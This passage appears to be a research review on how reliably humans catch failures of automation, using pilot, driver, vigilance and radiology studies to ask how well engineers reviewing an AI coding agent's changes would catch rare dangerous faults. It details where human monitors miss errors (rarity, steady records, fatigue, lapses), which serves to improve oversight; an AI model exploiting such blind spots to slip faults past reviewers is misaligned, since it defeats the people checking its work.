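Finally, people who notice a problem may have no practised response. Someone who has never seen the system fail has to work out what has happened, decide whether to believe it, and remember how to take over. This mostly slows their response, but when time is short, a slow response can become a miss. Someone who has already dealt with one failure can skip much of this.

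These explanations call for different remedies, so it would be useful to know how much each contributes. Researchers could separate them in several ways:

- Eye tracking can distinguish a person who never looked at the fault from one who looked straight at it and did not react.
- Recording the first glance, the first report of a problem and the first corrective action separately shows where the time goes.
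- A drill can teach people how to take over before they ever use the automation. If they then miss the first failure as often as untrained people do, lack of practice is not the reason.
- A failure in some other system can come first. If it makes people better at noticing a fault in the system under test, the cause must be a change in what they expect or where they look, because they have had no practice with that fault.
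- A rest shortly before the failure reduces fatigue but leaves the good record intact.

The evidence only partly separates them. The effect of competing tasks suggests that people look less, as does the experiment in which people relied on highlights. In the pooled pilot studies, pilots missed fewer later events overall, even though some of those events were failures of a different system from the first. That fits a change in expectation better than it fits practice with one fault. But the pooled result also includes repeats of the same kind of event, so it can't settle the question.

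### Why each person provides only one observation

A participant who notices a failure has learned that the system can fail, and the experimenter cannot undo this. The participant will probably check more often, be more suspicious, and know what to do, so their response to the next failure shows how well a warned and slightly practised person performs. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a related difficulty with self-driving cars: researchers need many repetitions to measure responses precisely, but drivers who repeatedly meet the same few failures become practised at handling them.

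Once someone has noticed one failure, a failure in a different system may not surprise them, because they may now suspect every system in the experiment. Someone who missed the first failure and never learned of it might be just as unsuspecting the next time, but retesting only those people would select the ones most likely to miss a failure.

These experiments need many participants because each person supplies only one observation. If 20 people each meet one failure and ten miss it, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between about 27% and 73%. A researcher needs about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 48% from one of 29%. Hooey and colleagues pooled studies because a single simulator experiment usually supplies one data point per pilot, which is too little to support firm conclusions or to generalise to other events.

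When each participant meets several failures, the average miss rate hides how often people miss the first one. Suppose people miss 48% of first failures and 29% of later ones, and each person meets 20 failures. The average miss rate will be about 30%. An experiment with ten participants would have 200 observations, but only ten would be of a first failure. A separate question is how much people improve when they are told to expect a failure, which researchers have tested by varying the instructions.

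### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Wickens and others hold that the more a system does for people, the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. This effect depends on the amount of automation, while the first-failure effect depends on the order of failures, so either could exist without the other. The two effects are related because someone who depends heavily on a system has more to lose from an unexpected failure.

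Griffiths and colleagues trace the main evidence to Onnasch and others' meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about the state of the task and performed worse when the automation failed. Most participants in this research were not professionals, and they typically experienced several failures in a session.

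Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern holds for experts doing realistic work. They tested eight teams of three experienced operators in a nuclear power plant simulator, where an automated aid helped the teams work through a checklist. Each team worked with four levels of automation and faced a fault every time. Performance did not get reliably worse as the automation did more, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved on the researchers' own measure.

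In a 2020 reply, Wickens and several co-authors argued that eight teams were too few to detect a difference. They also objected that the fault was in a valve, not the automation, and that the study did not compare routine with abnormal conditions. They added that nobody had validated the measure of awareness, which asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various readings had been. They thought more weight should be given to the operators' own ratings of the automation, which were significantly worse for the highest levels.

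Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a null result is still informative, and that those who predict an effect have to show it outside the laboratory. They suspect the effect is too small to matter in real work. They also defended their choice of fault, arguing that automation depends on sensors and equipment, and that in several airline accidents it worked as designed but received false information. This seems right, since the person in charge has to notice the problem, whatever its source.

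The critics have the better argument on statistical power. With eight teams, failing to find a difference is compatible with no effect and also with quite a large one. Three other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite in support have the same weakness. One had six participants, another had three in each condition, and the third, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had 20 controllers. The results of all three leaned in the direction that the lumberjack account predicts. A Bayesian analysis would be more informative than a non-significant test result, because it can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over "some effect".

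The nuclear study is also a poor test of surprise. A valve stayed open in all four scenarios, although the valve and the reason changed, so after the first scenario a team had good reason to expect a fault. Only eight of the study's 32 observations concern a team's first fault. If the researchers balanced the order of conditions, only two teams met their first fault at each level of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning are nevertheless right that evidence from students does not automatically apply to experts, and the evidence from experts is thin. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, by van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator with problems that developed gradually. The pilots noticed ice building up slightly sooner when flying by hand, but the difference was only marginally significant. Each pilot flew each scenario once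 by hand and once on autopilot, so they had already encountered the problem by the second flight.

Doing the work by hand doesn't always help people notice failures either. Gawron describes an experiment from 1977 in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulator without being able to see the ground. An autopilot controlled part of the flying, and the pilots missed failures only in the part they controlled themselves. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in simpler tracking tasks, where people who steered noticed failures sooner than people who only watched. To reconcile these results, William Rouse suggested in 1981 that steering helps if it gives people useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds to their work.

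The laboratory evidence therefore supports the lumberjack effect as a tendency with exceptions, such as the 2025 air traffic control experiment, in which the people with only highlighting missed the failure most often. A company cannot assume that its reviewers will notice a first failure merely because they still make the final decision or are experts. The studies of experts are too small to establish that expertise helps people notice a first failure, and almost none measured one after the system had worked reliably for more than a few hours.

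## How much better do people do when they know a failure is coming?

People respond faster and more correctly to a failure when they know one is coming. In the best-controlled experiment with pilots, 16 of 20 prioritized pushing the nose down when researchers had announced a stall, but only 6 did so when the stall surprised them. However, most comparisons of expected and unexpected events measure how well people handle something obvious. Few measure whether people notice a fault at all, so we can be much more confident that expecting faults helps people catch them than about how many more they catch.

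### How a test can warn its participants

A warning can be a plain announcement, or just the knowledge that one is taking part in an experiment. Participants can get it in at least five ways:

- **Instructions.** The experimenter tells participants that the system will or may fail. In the robotics company's trial, the engineers knew that some of the 20 changes were faulty.
- **The consent form.** A form that describes a study of how people catch AI errors tells participants what to look for. A form can also reassure them. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had people cross a virtual street in front of self-driving cars, and their form stated that a light on the car meant it was giving way. The first time the light came on and the car kept going, 19 of 53 people were on the road as it passed.
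- **Practice trials.** Someone who meets a failure while learning the task knows what one looks like before the measurements begin.
- **Repeated failures.** When the light misled the same 53 people again, 13 trials later, only five were on the road.
- **The study itself.** People who know that researchers are studying oversight can guess that there will be something to catch.

A regular pattern in the procedure can also warn participants that an event is coming. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), pilots sorted spoken numbers into odd and even during simulated emergencies. The number task always began shortly before the event, so the researchers added extra rounds at uneventful moments to keep pilots from treating it as a warning. A code review trial would have the same problem if every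 planted fault was in an unusually short change.

Warnings also differ in how much they reveal. A driver who knows exactly when and where a brake signal will appear only has to brake, while an engineer who knows that some changes are faulty still has to find the faults.

### Braking times

Green's much-cited 2000 review of driver reaction times identified expectation as the main influence on how quickly drivers brake, according to *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016). Green estimated a reaction time of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully anticipated signal, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. Surprise therefore roughly doubles the reaction time, and at 100 km/h a car travels about 21 metres in the extra 0.75 seconds.

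These estimates come from many different experiments, and an object that moves into the road differs from a brake light in other ways besides how much a driver expects it. Critics also objected that a single figure for surprise ignores urgency. On real roads, unwarned drivers who were about four seconds from a collision braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average. That is longer than Green's figure for drivers who anticipate the signal, but less than twice as long. The estimates also leave out drivers who missed the hazard altogether, because braking time can only be measured for drivers who brake.

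### Airline pilots

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the three emergencies: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones they had practised in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in a form they had not met before, the pilots took longer to respond and frequently struggled or made critical errors.

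Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills don't include recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. The emergency in the experiment was less expected than the practised version and also looked different, so we can't tell from Casner's results how much of the difficulty came from surprise alone. A test of code review can differ from real work in both ways if the engineers know about the seeded errors and those errors look like textbook bugs.

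Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to isolate the effect of surprise. Their 20 airline pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations in a simulator, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same test stall twice, once with surprise and once without, in an order that varied between pilots.

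Before one of the two test stalls, the researchers told the pilot that the aircraft would stall as it crossed a landmark after three minutes. Before the other, the pilot believed that the stall exercises were over and that the session was moving on to illusions of motion. To support this false story, the researchers had put questions about such illusions in the opening questionnaire. The unexpected stall began about five seconds before a landmark, while the pilot was looking away from the main displays to rate how sick he felt.

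| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when the stall was announced | Pilots who did it when the stall was a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Give priority to pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond fully to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

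When the stall came without warning, 14 of the 20 pilots followed less of the procedure than when they were warned, and none followed more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although the researchers caution that the sickness question probably caused some of this delay. Every pilot still recovered safely from the stall, and they lost only about 185 feet more height on average when surprised.

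Surprise may impair pilots more on ordinary flights than it did in the experiment, because even the surprised pilots had practised stall recovery earlier in the session. The effect may be smaller for people who know a procedure thoroughly. Many of the pilots missed parts of the procedure even with a warning, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that full training would make performance resistant to surprise.

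The result may also not carry over to people who read code, because the unannounced stall both surprised and startled the pilots, while a dangerous line of code can surprise an engineer but won't startle her. Psychologists define surprise as a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected, and startle as a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unannounced stall, compared with 1.4 for the announced one, and their startle at 4.3, compared with 1.2.

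Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise by putting 26 professional pilots through eight flights, six of which contained an abnormal event such as a lightning strike or a false stall alarm. The pilots also sorted spoken numbers, a task that measured their spare mental capacity. They took 49 milliseconds longer to sort the numbers for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no separate effect. Reviewers would have less to fear from unexpected errors if startle did all the harm, but the study doesn't show that, because a person can sort numbers quickly while misjudging the emergency. The pilots also had good reason to expect something odd on each flight, since the researchers had explained startle and surprise to them beforehand. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to demand much rethinking.

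### What people hear about a system's reliability

A stall sets off a warning that is hard to miss. To learn whether expecting a failure affects whether people notice it, researchers need to use a failure that people can miss and change what people expect without letting them experience other failures.

Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested the effect of expectations in simulated air traffic control. They told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and it failed once, when stated reliability was either high or low, by missing a pair of aircraft on course to come too close. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. They had not seen the automation fail before, so the difference came from the instructions.

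This result is the most relevant to a code reviewer, since the participants had to find an inconspicuous fault. It also suggests that a company could lower its catch rate by telling staff how rarely its agent makes mistakes. However, the experiment compared two levels of stated reliability, not a known test with ordinary work. The difference in catch rate between a reviewer who knows that half the changes are faulty and one who has seen 5,000 good changes could be considerably larger.

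General warnings can also fail. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag, neither of which the system would avoid. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Some drivers received reminders to supervise the system, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither these reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities prevented the crashes.

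The researchers conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. This explanation fits the finding that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed, because a person who expects the car to brake has no reason to step in. The experiment is strong evidence that looking at a hazard is not enough to make a driver act. It cannot establish how much a specific warning would have helped, because it had no group of drivers who knew that an object was about to appear.

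Warnings that come from the situation itself may wear off quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) let 40 people watch videos while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway, without telling them about the system's limits. The participants monitored the driving more closely in heavy rain, when the car also swerved slightly and half of their pay seemed to depend on how well they drove. On another drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Monitoring increased as soon as the failure started and decreased as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected it to decrease gradually.

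Drivers in this experiment could see the danger, and rain or a swerve gave them a cue to be more careful. The robotics engineer has no such cue when she reads a tidy change that has passed every test.

### Why repeated failures give a favourable estimate

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole and colleagues tested each person on repeated failures. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on 192 short drives round a bend. A few seconds into every drive, the steering went wrong without an alarm. Some faults hardly mattered, while others needed quick action. The participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle to take control. On half of the drives, they also had to listen for certain spoken letters.

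The car left the road on only nine drives, or 0.25% of the total. Listening for letters reduced the safety margin by about a tenth of a second. On 2.5% of drives, participants took over before anything had gone wrong, which suggests that they were waiting for the fault.

After a few drives, a participant knew that the steering would fail, how it would fail and roughly when. The road was also empty, and there was little else to look at. The simulator may have made the task harder by not moving or producing engine noise that could have revealed the fault. But most of the differences from real driving made the task easier, and Mole and colleagues describe their predictions as a best case.

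Their results also allow a rough calculation of how much a delay would matter. Let F be the number of seconds in which the car would leave the road if nobody acted. Without the listening task, the average participant took over with this much time to spare:

time to spare = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

On a typical motorway bend, a car that stops steering leaves its lane after about 2.7 seconds, which leaves about 1.3 seconds after the driver takes over. The researchers assume that the driver needs at least half a second to steer back safely. They then add a delay of one second, roughly how much slower drivers are when a planned handover of control is unpredictable than when they have been through one before. This leaves 0.3 seconds, less than the driver needs. On a tighter bend on a country road, the car leaves its lane after about 1.6 seconds, so with the added delay it would be out of its lane before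 the driver took over.

With the extra one-second delay, the researchers' model predicts that more than 75% of failures on these bends would end with the car out of its lane. Without the delay, it predicts 1.3% for a failure that gives the driver two seconds. The 75% is an extrapolation, since no participant faced a surprise failure after a long reliable drive, and the one-second delay comes from handovers in which the car alerts the driver. But the calculation shows why a test with repeated failures can be badly misleading when time is short, because a delay that looks small in an average can turn most successes into failures.

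### Noticing, understanding and acting in time

A warning can help a person notice a problem, understand it, or act on it in time. A reviewer who works without a deadline depends mainly on noticing and understanding. The robotics engineer can leave a change open until the next morning, so it makes no difference whether she reacts in one second or two. A company can learn almost nothing about her catch rate from the braking times or from the prediction that 75% of cars would leave their lane. Those figures are much more relevant to a person who watches an agent live and has to stop it before it deletes a database.

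Even with plenty of time, a reviewer has to notice a problem, because someone who hasn't seen one has no reason to keep looking. The engineer has no deadline, but her time is still limited. With 40 changes to review in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 12 minutes for each, which she can divide as she chooses. She could spend an hour on the most suspicious change if she knew that one of the day's changes contained a dangerous fault, but on an ordinary day she has no reason to.

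Understanding matters just as much, and something similar to the test-track crashes can happen in code review. The engineer may read the line that lets the robot arm move at full speed but not recognise the fault, because she assumes that another part of the program limits the speed when a person is near. If she knew that the change was faulty, she would probably check that assumption.

The experiments provide the least evidence about what reviewers most need to do, which is find faults that are easy to overlook. Only the air traffic control experiment with stated reliability directly tested whether expecting a fault helps people find one of this kind. The pilots in Casner's and Landman's experiments mostly had to recognise a problem whose effects were already noticeable, and then respond correctly. The fall from 16 pilots to 6 therefore can't be used to calculate how often reviewers would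 catch faults in code.

### Are professional reviewers always on notice?

A company could reply that its reviewers need no warning, because looking for errors is their job. On this view, they already assume that every change contains errors, so a test measures their normal performance even if they are told that it contains seeded errors.

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument because they too have a standing duty to expect trouble. They train for stalls and engine failures, and they have every reason to expect an emergency in a simulator. Casner's pilots still made critical errors when the emergency took an unfamiliar form. Landman's pilots had practised stalls in the same session, but a false story about what would come next made most of them follow less of the procedure. According to Landman and colleagues, pilots left "performance mode" because they believed a new phase of the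 experiment had begun. An engineer may make a similar shift when a test ends and she returns to her usual work.

Knowing that a failure is coming is also a matter of degree. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) adopts the US aviation regulator's definition of unexpected events as ones that "surprise the pilot by violating expectations". A reviewer can know that errors are possible and still not expect one in the next code change. Even a perfectly rational reviewer should treat the same evidence differently depending on how common faults are. Suppose that an odd line of code is 100 times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. In a test where half of the changes are faulty, a change containing that line is 99% likely to be faulty. If only one change in 5,000 is faulty, the likelihood is about 2%, and the reviewer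 may reasonably dismiss the line.

Surprise may hurt reviewers less than it hurts pilots. A pilot has an aircraft to fly, whereas a reviewer can give her whole attention to finding faults, and people notice automation failures better without competing tasks. Experience may also help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the number task during the flights. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect, but they don't show that it is zero. The company can find out by measuring how often its reviewers catch the same faults with and without a warning. If reviewers are always expecting faults, the two catch rates should be about the same.

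## What happens to detection as review continues and errors become rarer?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and probably also when the system they are checking has a steady record. They often miss more as a session goes on, but most of the experiments that show this resemble live watching much more than code review. These three influences are easy to confuse in a short test, because during an hour of checking an automated system, a participant gets tired, learns how rare the errors are and sees the system do well. Molloy and Parasuraman found that people noticed a single failure more often early in a session than late, and any of the three could have contributed.

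In ordinary work, some of these influences can be present without others. After a weekend the robotics engineer is rested, but she still expects faults to be rare. If the company replaced its agent with another that made equally few mistakes, faults would be just as rare, but she would have no experience of the new agent to rely on.

### Time on task

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of long watches in 1948. His participants watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in steps, and had to report an occasional double step. Detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The paper also reproduces curves from three laboratories,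 all with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

Such a decline can come from lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion, or lapses of attention. Suppose that late in the afternoon the engineer opens a change containing a dangerous line. If her sensitivity has dropped, the line looks much like a sound one to her. If her criterion has become stricter, she notices that the line is odd but wants more evidence before she sends the change back. If her attention lapses, she approves the change without taking in what the line says.

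Better tools can raise a reviewer's sensitivity, and a reason to expect faults can loosen her criterion, but lapses of attention call for a break or a second reviewer. Lapses also limit the catch rate. If the engineer is inattentive for 7% of changes and approves all of those, she will catch at most 93% of faults on average, however obvious they are.

For years the largest body of evidence suggested that people on watch lose sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size (the fall from the first to the last part of a session, divided by a measure of random variation) was 0.71. They concluded that the loss was real and occurred in many more kinds of task than researchers had believed.

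Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an artefact. When people adopt a stricter criterion, both their detections and their false alarms should fall. But in many vigilance experiments people raise almost no false alarms from the start, so only detections can fall much, and the standard formulas then give a lower sensitivity even if people have only become more reluctant to respond. In their own experiment, people watched a stream of words for names of four-legged animals. Some also saw names of other animals, which they could mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the targets with responses to these near-misses showed that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact exists but think it doesn't justify dismissing sensitivity loss altogether.

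In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied how obvious signals were to separate three explanations for why detection declines over time. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal mostly makes a person miss borderline ones. Lower sensitivity narrows the gap in detection between weak and strong signals, and lapses of attention make the person miss even the most obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani tested 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

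The case for lost sensitivity has weakened since then. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied the same method to existing data from 553 people and found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no robust loss of sensitivity. They suggest that the earlier experiment found a loss because participants had to remember a standard for comparison, and the memory faded. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment with 356 people that used fast, noisy displays to provoke a loss of sensitivity, but produced decisive evidence against one. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in a preregistered replication titled *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attribute most of the decline to the criterion and to lapses.

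One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which supports the idea that people at first expect too many signals, then adjust how many they report to match the true rate. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, the share of displays with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. The criterion became stricter as the session went on, mainly where targets were rare, and sensitivity did not fall.

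If this explanation is right, some of what looks like fatigue in a short test is participants learning that errors are rare. A reviewer in her sixth month already knows this, so she would probably start each day with the strict criterion that test participants reach only at the end of a session, and a break would not loosen it.

Much of the decline within a session may not carry over to code review. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view, and a faulty line of code stays in view until the engineer moves on. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell mainly in tasks with an event at least every 2.5 seconds, whereas the engineer has an average of 12 minutes for each change. Practice may also help. One researcher reported at a 1961 symposium on vigilance that people detected more signals and made fewer false reports from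 one day to the next.

Tasks that require thought have also given very inconsistent results. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine monitoring a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether, taken together, they were high enough to indicate malicious activity, which they were on 20% of trials. Over 12 minutes, the detection rate of the 180 people analysed fell by only about one percentage point. Lapses rose from about 5% to 7% of trials, but people became slightly better at judging the numbers, and their criterion stayed the same. The instructions had told them roughly what criterion to use, so they did not have to learn it.

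In an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues that also used digits, detection fell by about 35 points between the first six minutes and the next six. Signals appeared on at most 2% of trials. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this difference in signal rate may be a reason for the much larger decline, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

An experienced reviewer who works at her own pace may therefore detect errors almost as well after an hour as at the start. Someone who watches an agent live, with actions that appear and vanish within seconds, is in a situation much closer to that of Mackworth's participants and has more reason to take breaks.

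### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can take as long as they like to search. Participants in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, but a radiologist can study an image until she decides to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this kind of search with pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

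Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after many pictures without a target, people give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people often see the rare target, but only as they are pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 people look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, and fruit and vegetables, and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer. Without this key, misses rose from 10% to 31% as tools became rare. With it, people missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect on searches that people can correct, but that goes a little too far given the remaining difference and the only ten people in each group.

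Slips of this kind matter most when an agent asks for permission at every step. Someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times may click it again just as they notice that the next command deletes a database. A delay of a few seconds before the command runs would let them cancel it. An engineer who spends 12 minutes reviewing a change is unlikely to approve it by reflex.

For the same reason, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained many misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed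 15 of the 50 added cancers, and none reported recognising an added case.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

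| Search | Missed when half of the cases had a target | Missed when 1–2% had one |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner: baggage-like pictures | 7% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff: tools, no corrections | 10% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff: tools, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% |
| Evans and colleagues: mammograms | 12% | 30% |

Evans and colleagues knew of no other prevalence study that had placed cases with a known answer in normal working conditions. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers at work, two and a half times as many as in the laboratory test. With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly lie between about 19% and 44%. Some of the 50 were cancers that a radiologist had already overlooked once, before a later screening found them, so 30% is not an estimate of how many cancers the clinic misses in general. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew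 that they were in a study, so the comparison mixes the effects of rarity and forewarning. That is less of a problem for a company that wants to know how a test compares with real work than for a psychologist who wants to isolate rarity, because a forewarned test of code reviewers differs from their real work in both respects.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the view that rarity mainly affects the criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so publication bias may have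 inflated the average.

Feedback may make the problem worse. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In one study of road hazards, rarity increased misses only when people received feedback. But the effect also occurred without feedback, both in Fleck and Mitroff's work and among the radiologists in the clinic, who heard nothing about the test cancers they missed. The effect might be slightly weaker in code review, since an engineer seldom learns whether she was right to approve a change, but she may take it as confirmation when nothing goes wrong.

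Attempts to make people search more slowly or thoroughly have mostly failed to reduce misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across six experiments from showing people where they had looked. Short periods of practice with frequent targets have worked better.

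The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People often picked the real target. But the effect returned when a later experiment also asked them to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. People can evidently find a rare target and still dismiss it. An engineer who had to name the riskiest line in every change might likewise pick the right line and still approve the change.

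Errors in all of these experiments were far more common than in the robotics example, which has one dangerous fault in 5,000 changes, or 0.02%. Most of the low-rate conditions in the meta-analysis lie between 2% and 5%. Across those studies, the criterion shift grew roughly in proportion to the gap between the two target rates. If that pattern continued, a further fall from 1% to 0.02% would have almost no effect on the criterion.

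Results from a game suggest that people are more likely to miss rarer items. Its players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found 27% of these ultra-rare items, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The ultra-rare items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so rarity may not explain all of the difference. But dangerous faults in code also come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than faults as a whole. A reviewer could catch a good share of faults overall and still miss most of the unusual ones.

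### A steady record of good work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also used the three flight tasks to test whether people check an automated system differently when its performance is constant than when it varies. The automation handled a fixed share of engine malfunctions for some participants and a share that alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant automation were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

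People whose automation kept changing probably had regular reminders to check it. If so, consistent performance can make people less watchful even when the system is not especially good. The finding applies most directly to reviewers who have other work to do, because the same researchers found no such loss when people only had to watch the engines. A coding agent is also far more reliable than automation that fails several times in a session, so an engineer reviewing its work has fewer reminders than anyone in that experiment.

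A steady record may also make people slower to notice when a system gets worse, for example after an update to an AI model. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Participants first got used to an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time, usually over 60 trials. During the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. They checked individual results and pressed a button when they thought the aid had become less reliable.

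The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted make it possible to calculate the chance that a typical participant had reported a decline by the end of the 100 trials:

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who had started with the better aid were less likely to report a small drop, even though it was no harder to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, whereas a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth. They seem to have wanted more evidence before reporting a decline, as Tan and colleagues also suggest. With this caution, they made far fewer false reports when nothing had changed, and it hardly affected whether they reported a large drop. People were slow to report drops with either aid, and after 20 trials the chance that they had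 reported even a 10-point drop was only about 14%.

A decline was much easier to notice in this experiment than it is in code review. The participants knew they had to watch for one, and even the better aid made about ten errors in 100 trials. Suppose an update made the robotics company's agent ten times as dangerous, with one dangerous fault in 500 changes instead of one in 5,000. The engineer's next 100 changes would still have an 82% chance of containing no dangerous fault, so even a perfect reviewer would usually have nothing to notice.

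### What an hour of frequent errors leaves out

An hour-long test in which many changes are faulty can show whether an engineer recognises a dangerous fault when she is looking for one. This is useful because an engineer who fails the test is unlikely to do better at work. But the test cannot show how much evidence she will want before sending a change back in her sixth month on the job. Finding two or three faults in the first half hour gives her good reason to suspect every odd line, unlike her ordinary work, where faults are rarer. Testing more engineers would measure the test's catch rate more precisely, but it would not make the test more like ordinary work.

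The company also can't solve the problem by making faults as rare in the test as they are in practice. If one change in 5,000 has a dangerous fault and each change takes 12 minutes to review, reviewers would need about 1,000 hours to encounter one. A longer test with frequent faults would show whether engineers tire during the day, but not how months of reviewing good work change their expectations. It would also show little about lapses, because an engineer may read 20 test changes with more interest than the last 20 of 5,000 routine ones.

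The company cannot estimate the combined loss in detection by adding the loss from rarity in one experiment to the loss from a steady record in another. To the engineer, 5,000 good changes are evidence both that faults are rare and that this agent is reliable. If both beliefs make her criterion for reporting a fault stricter, adding the two losses could count the same shift in her criterion twice.

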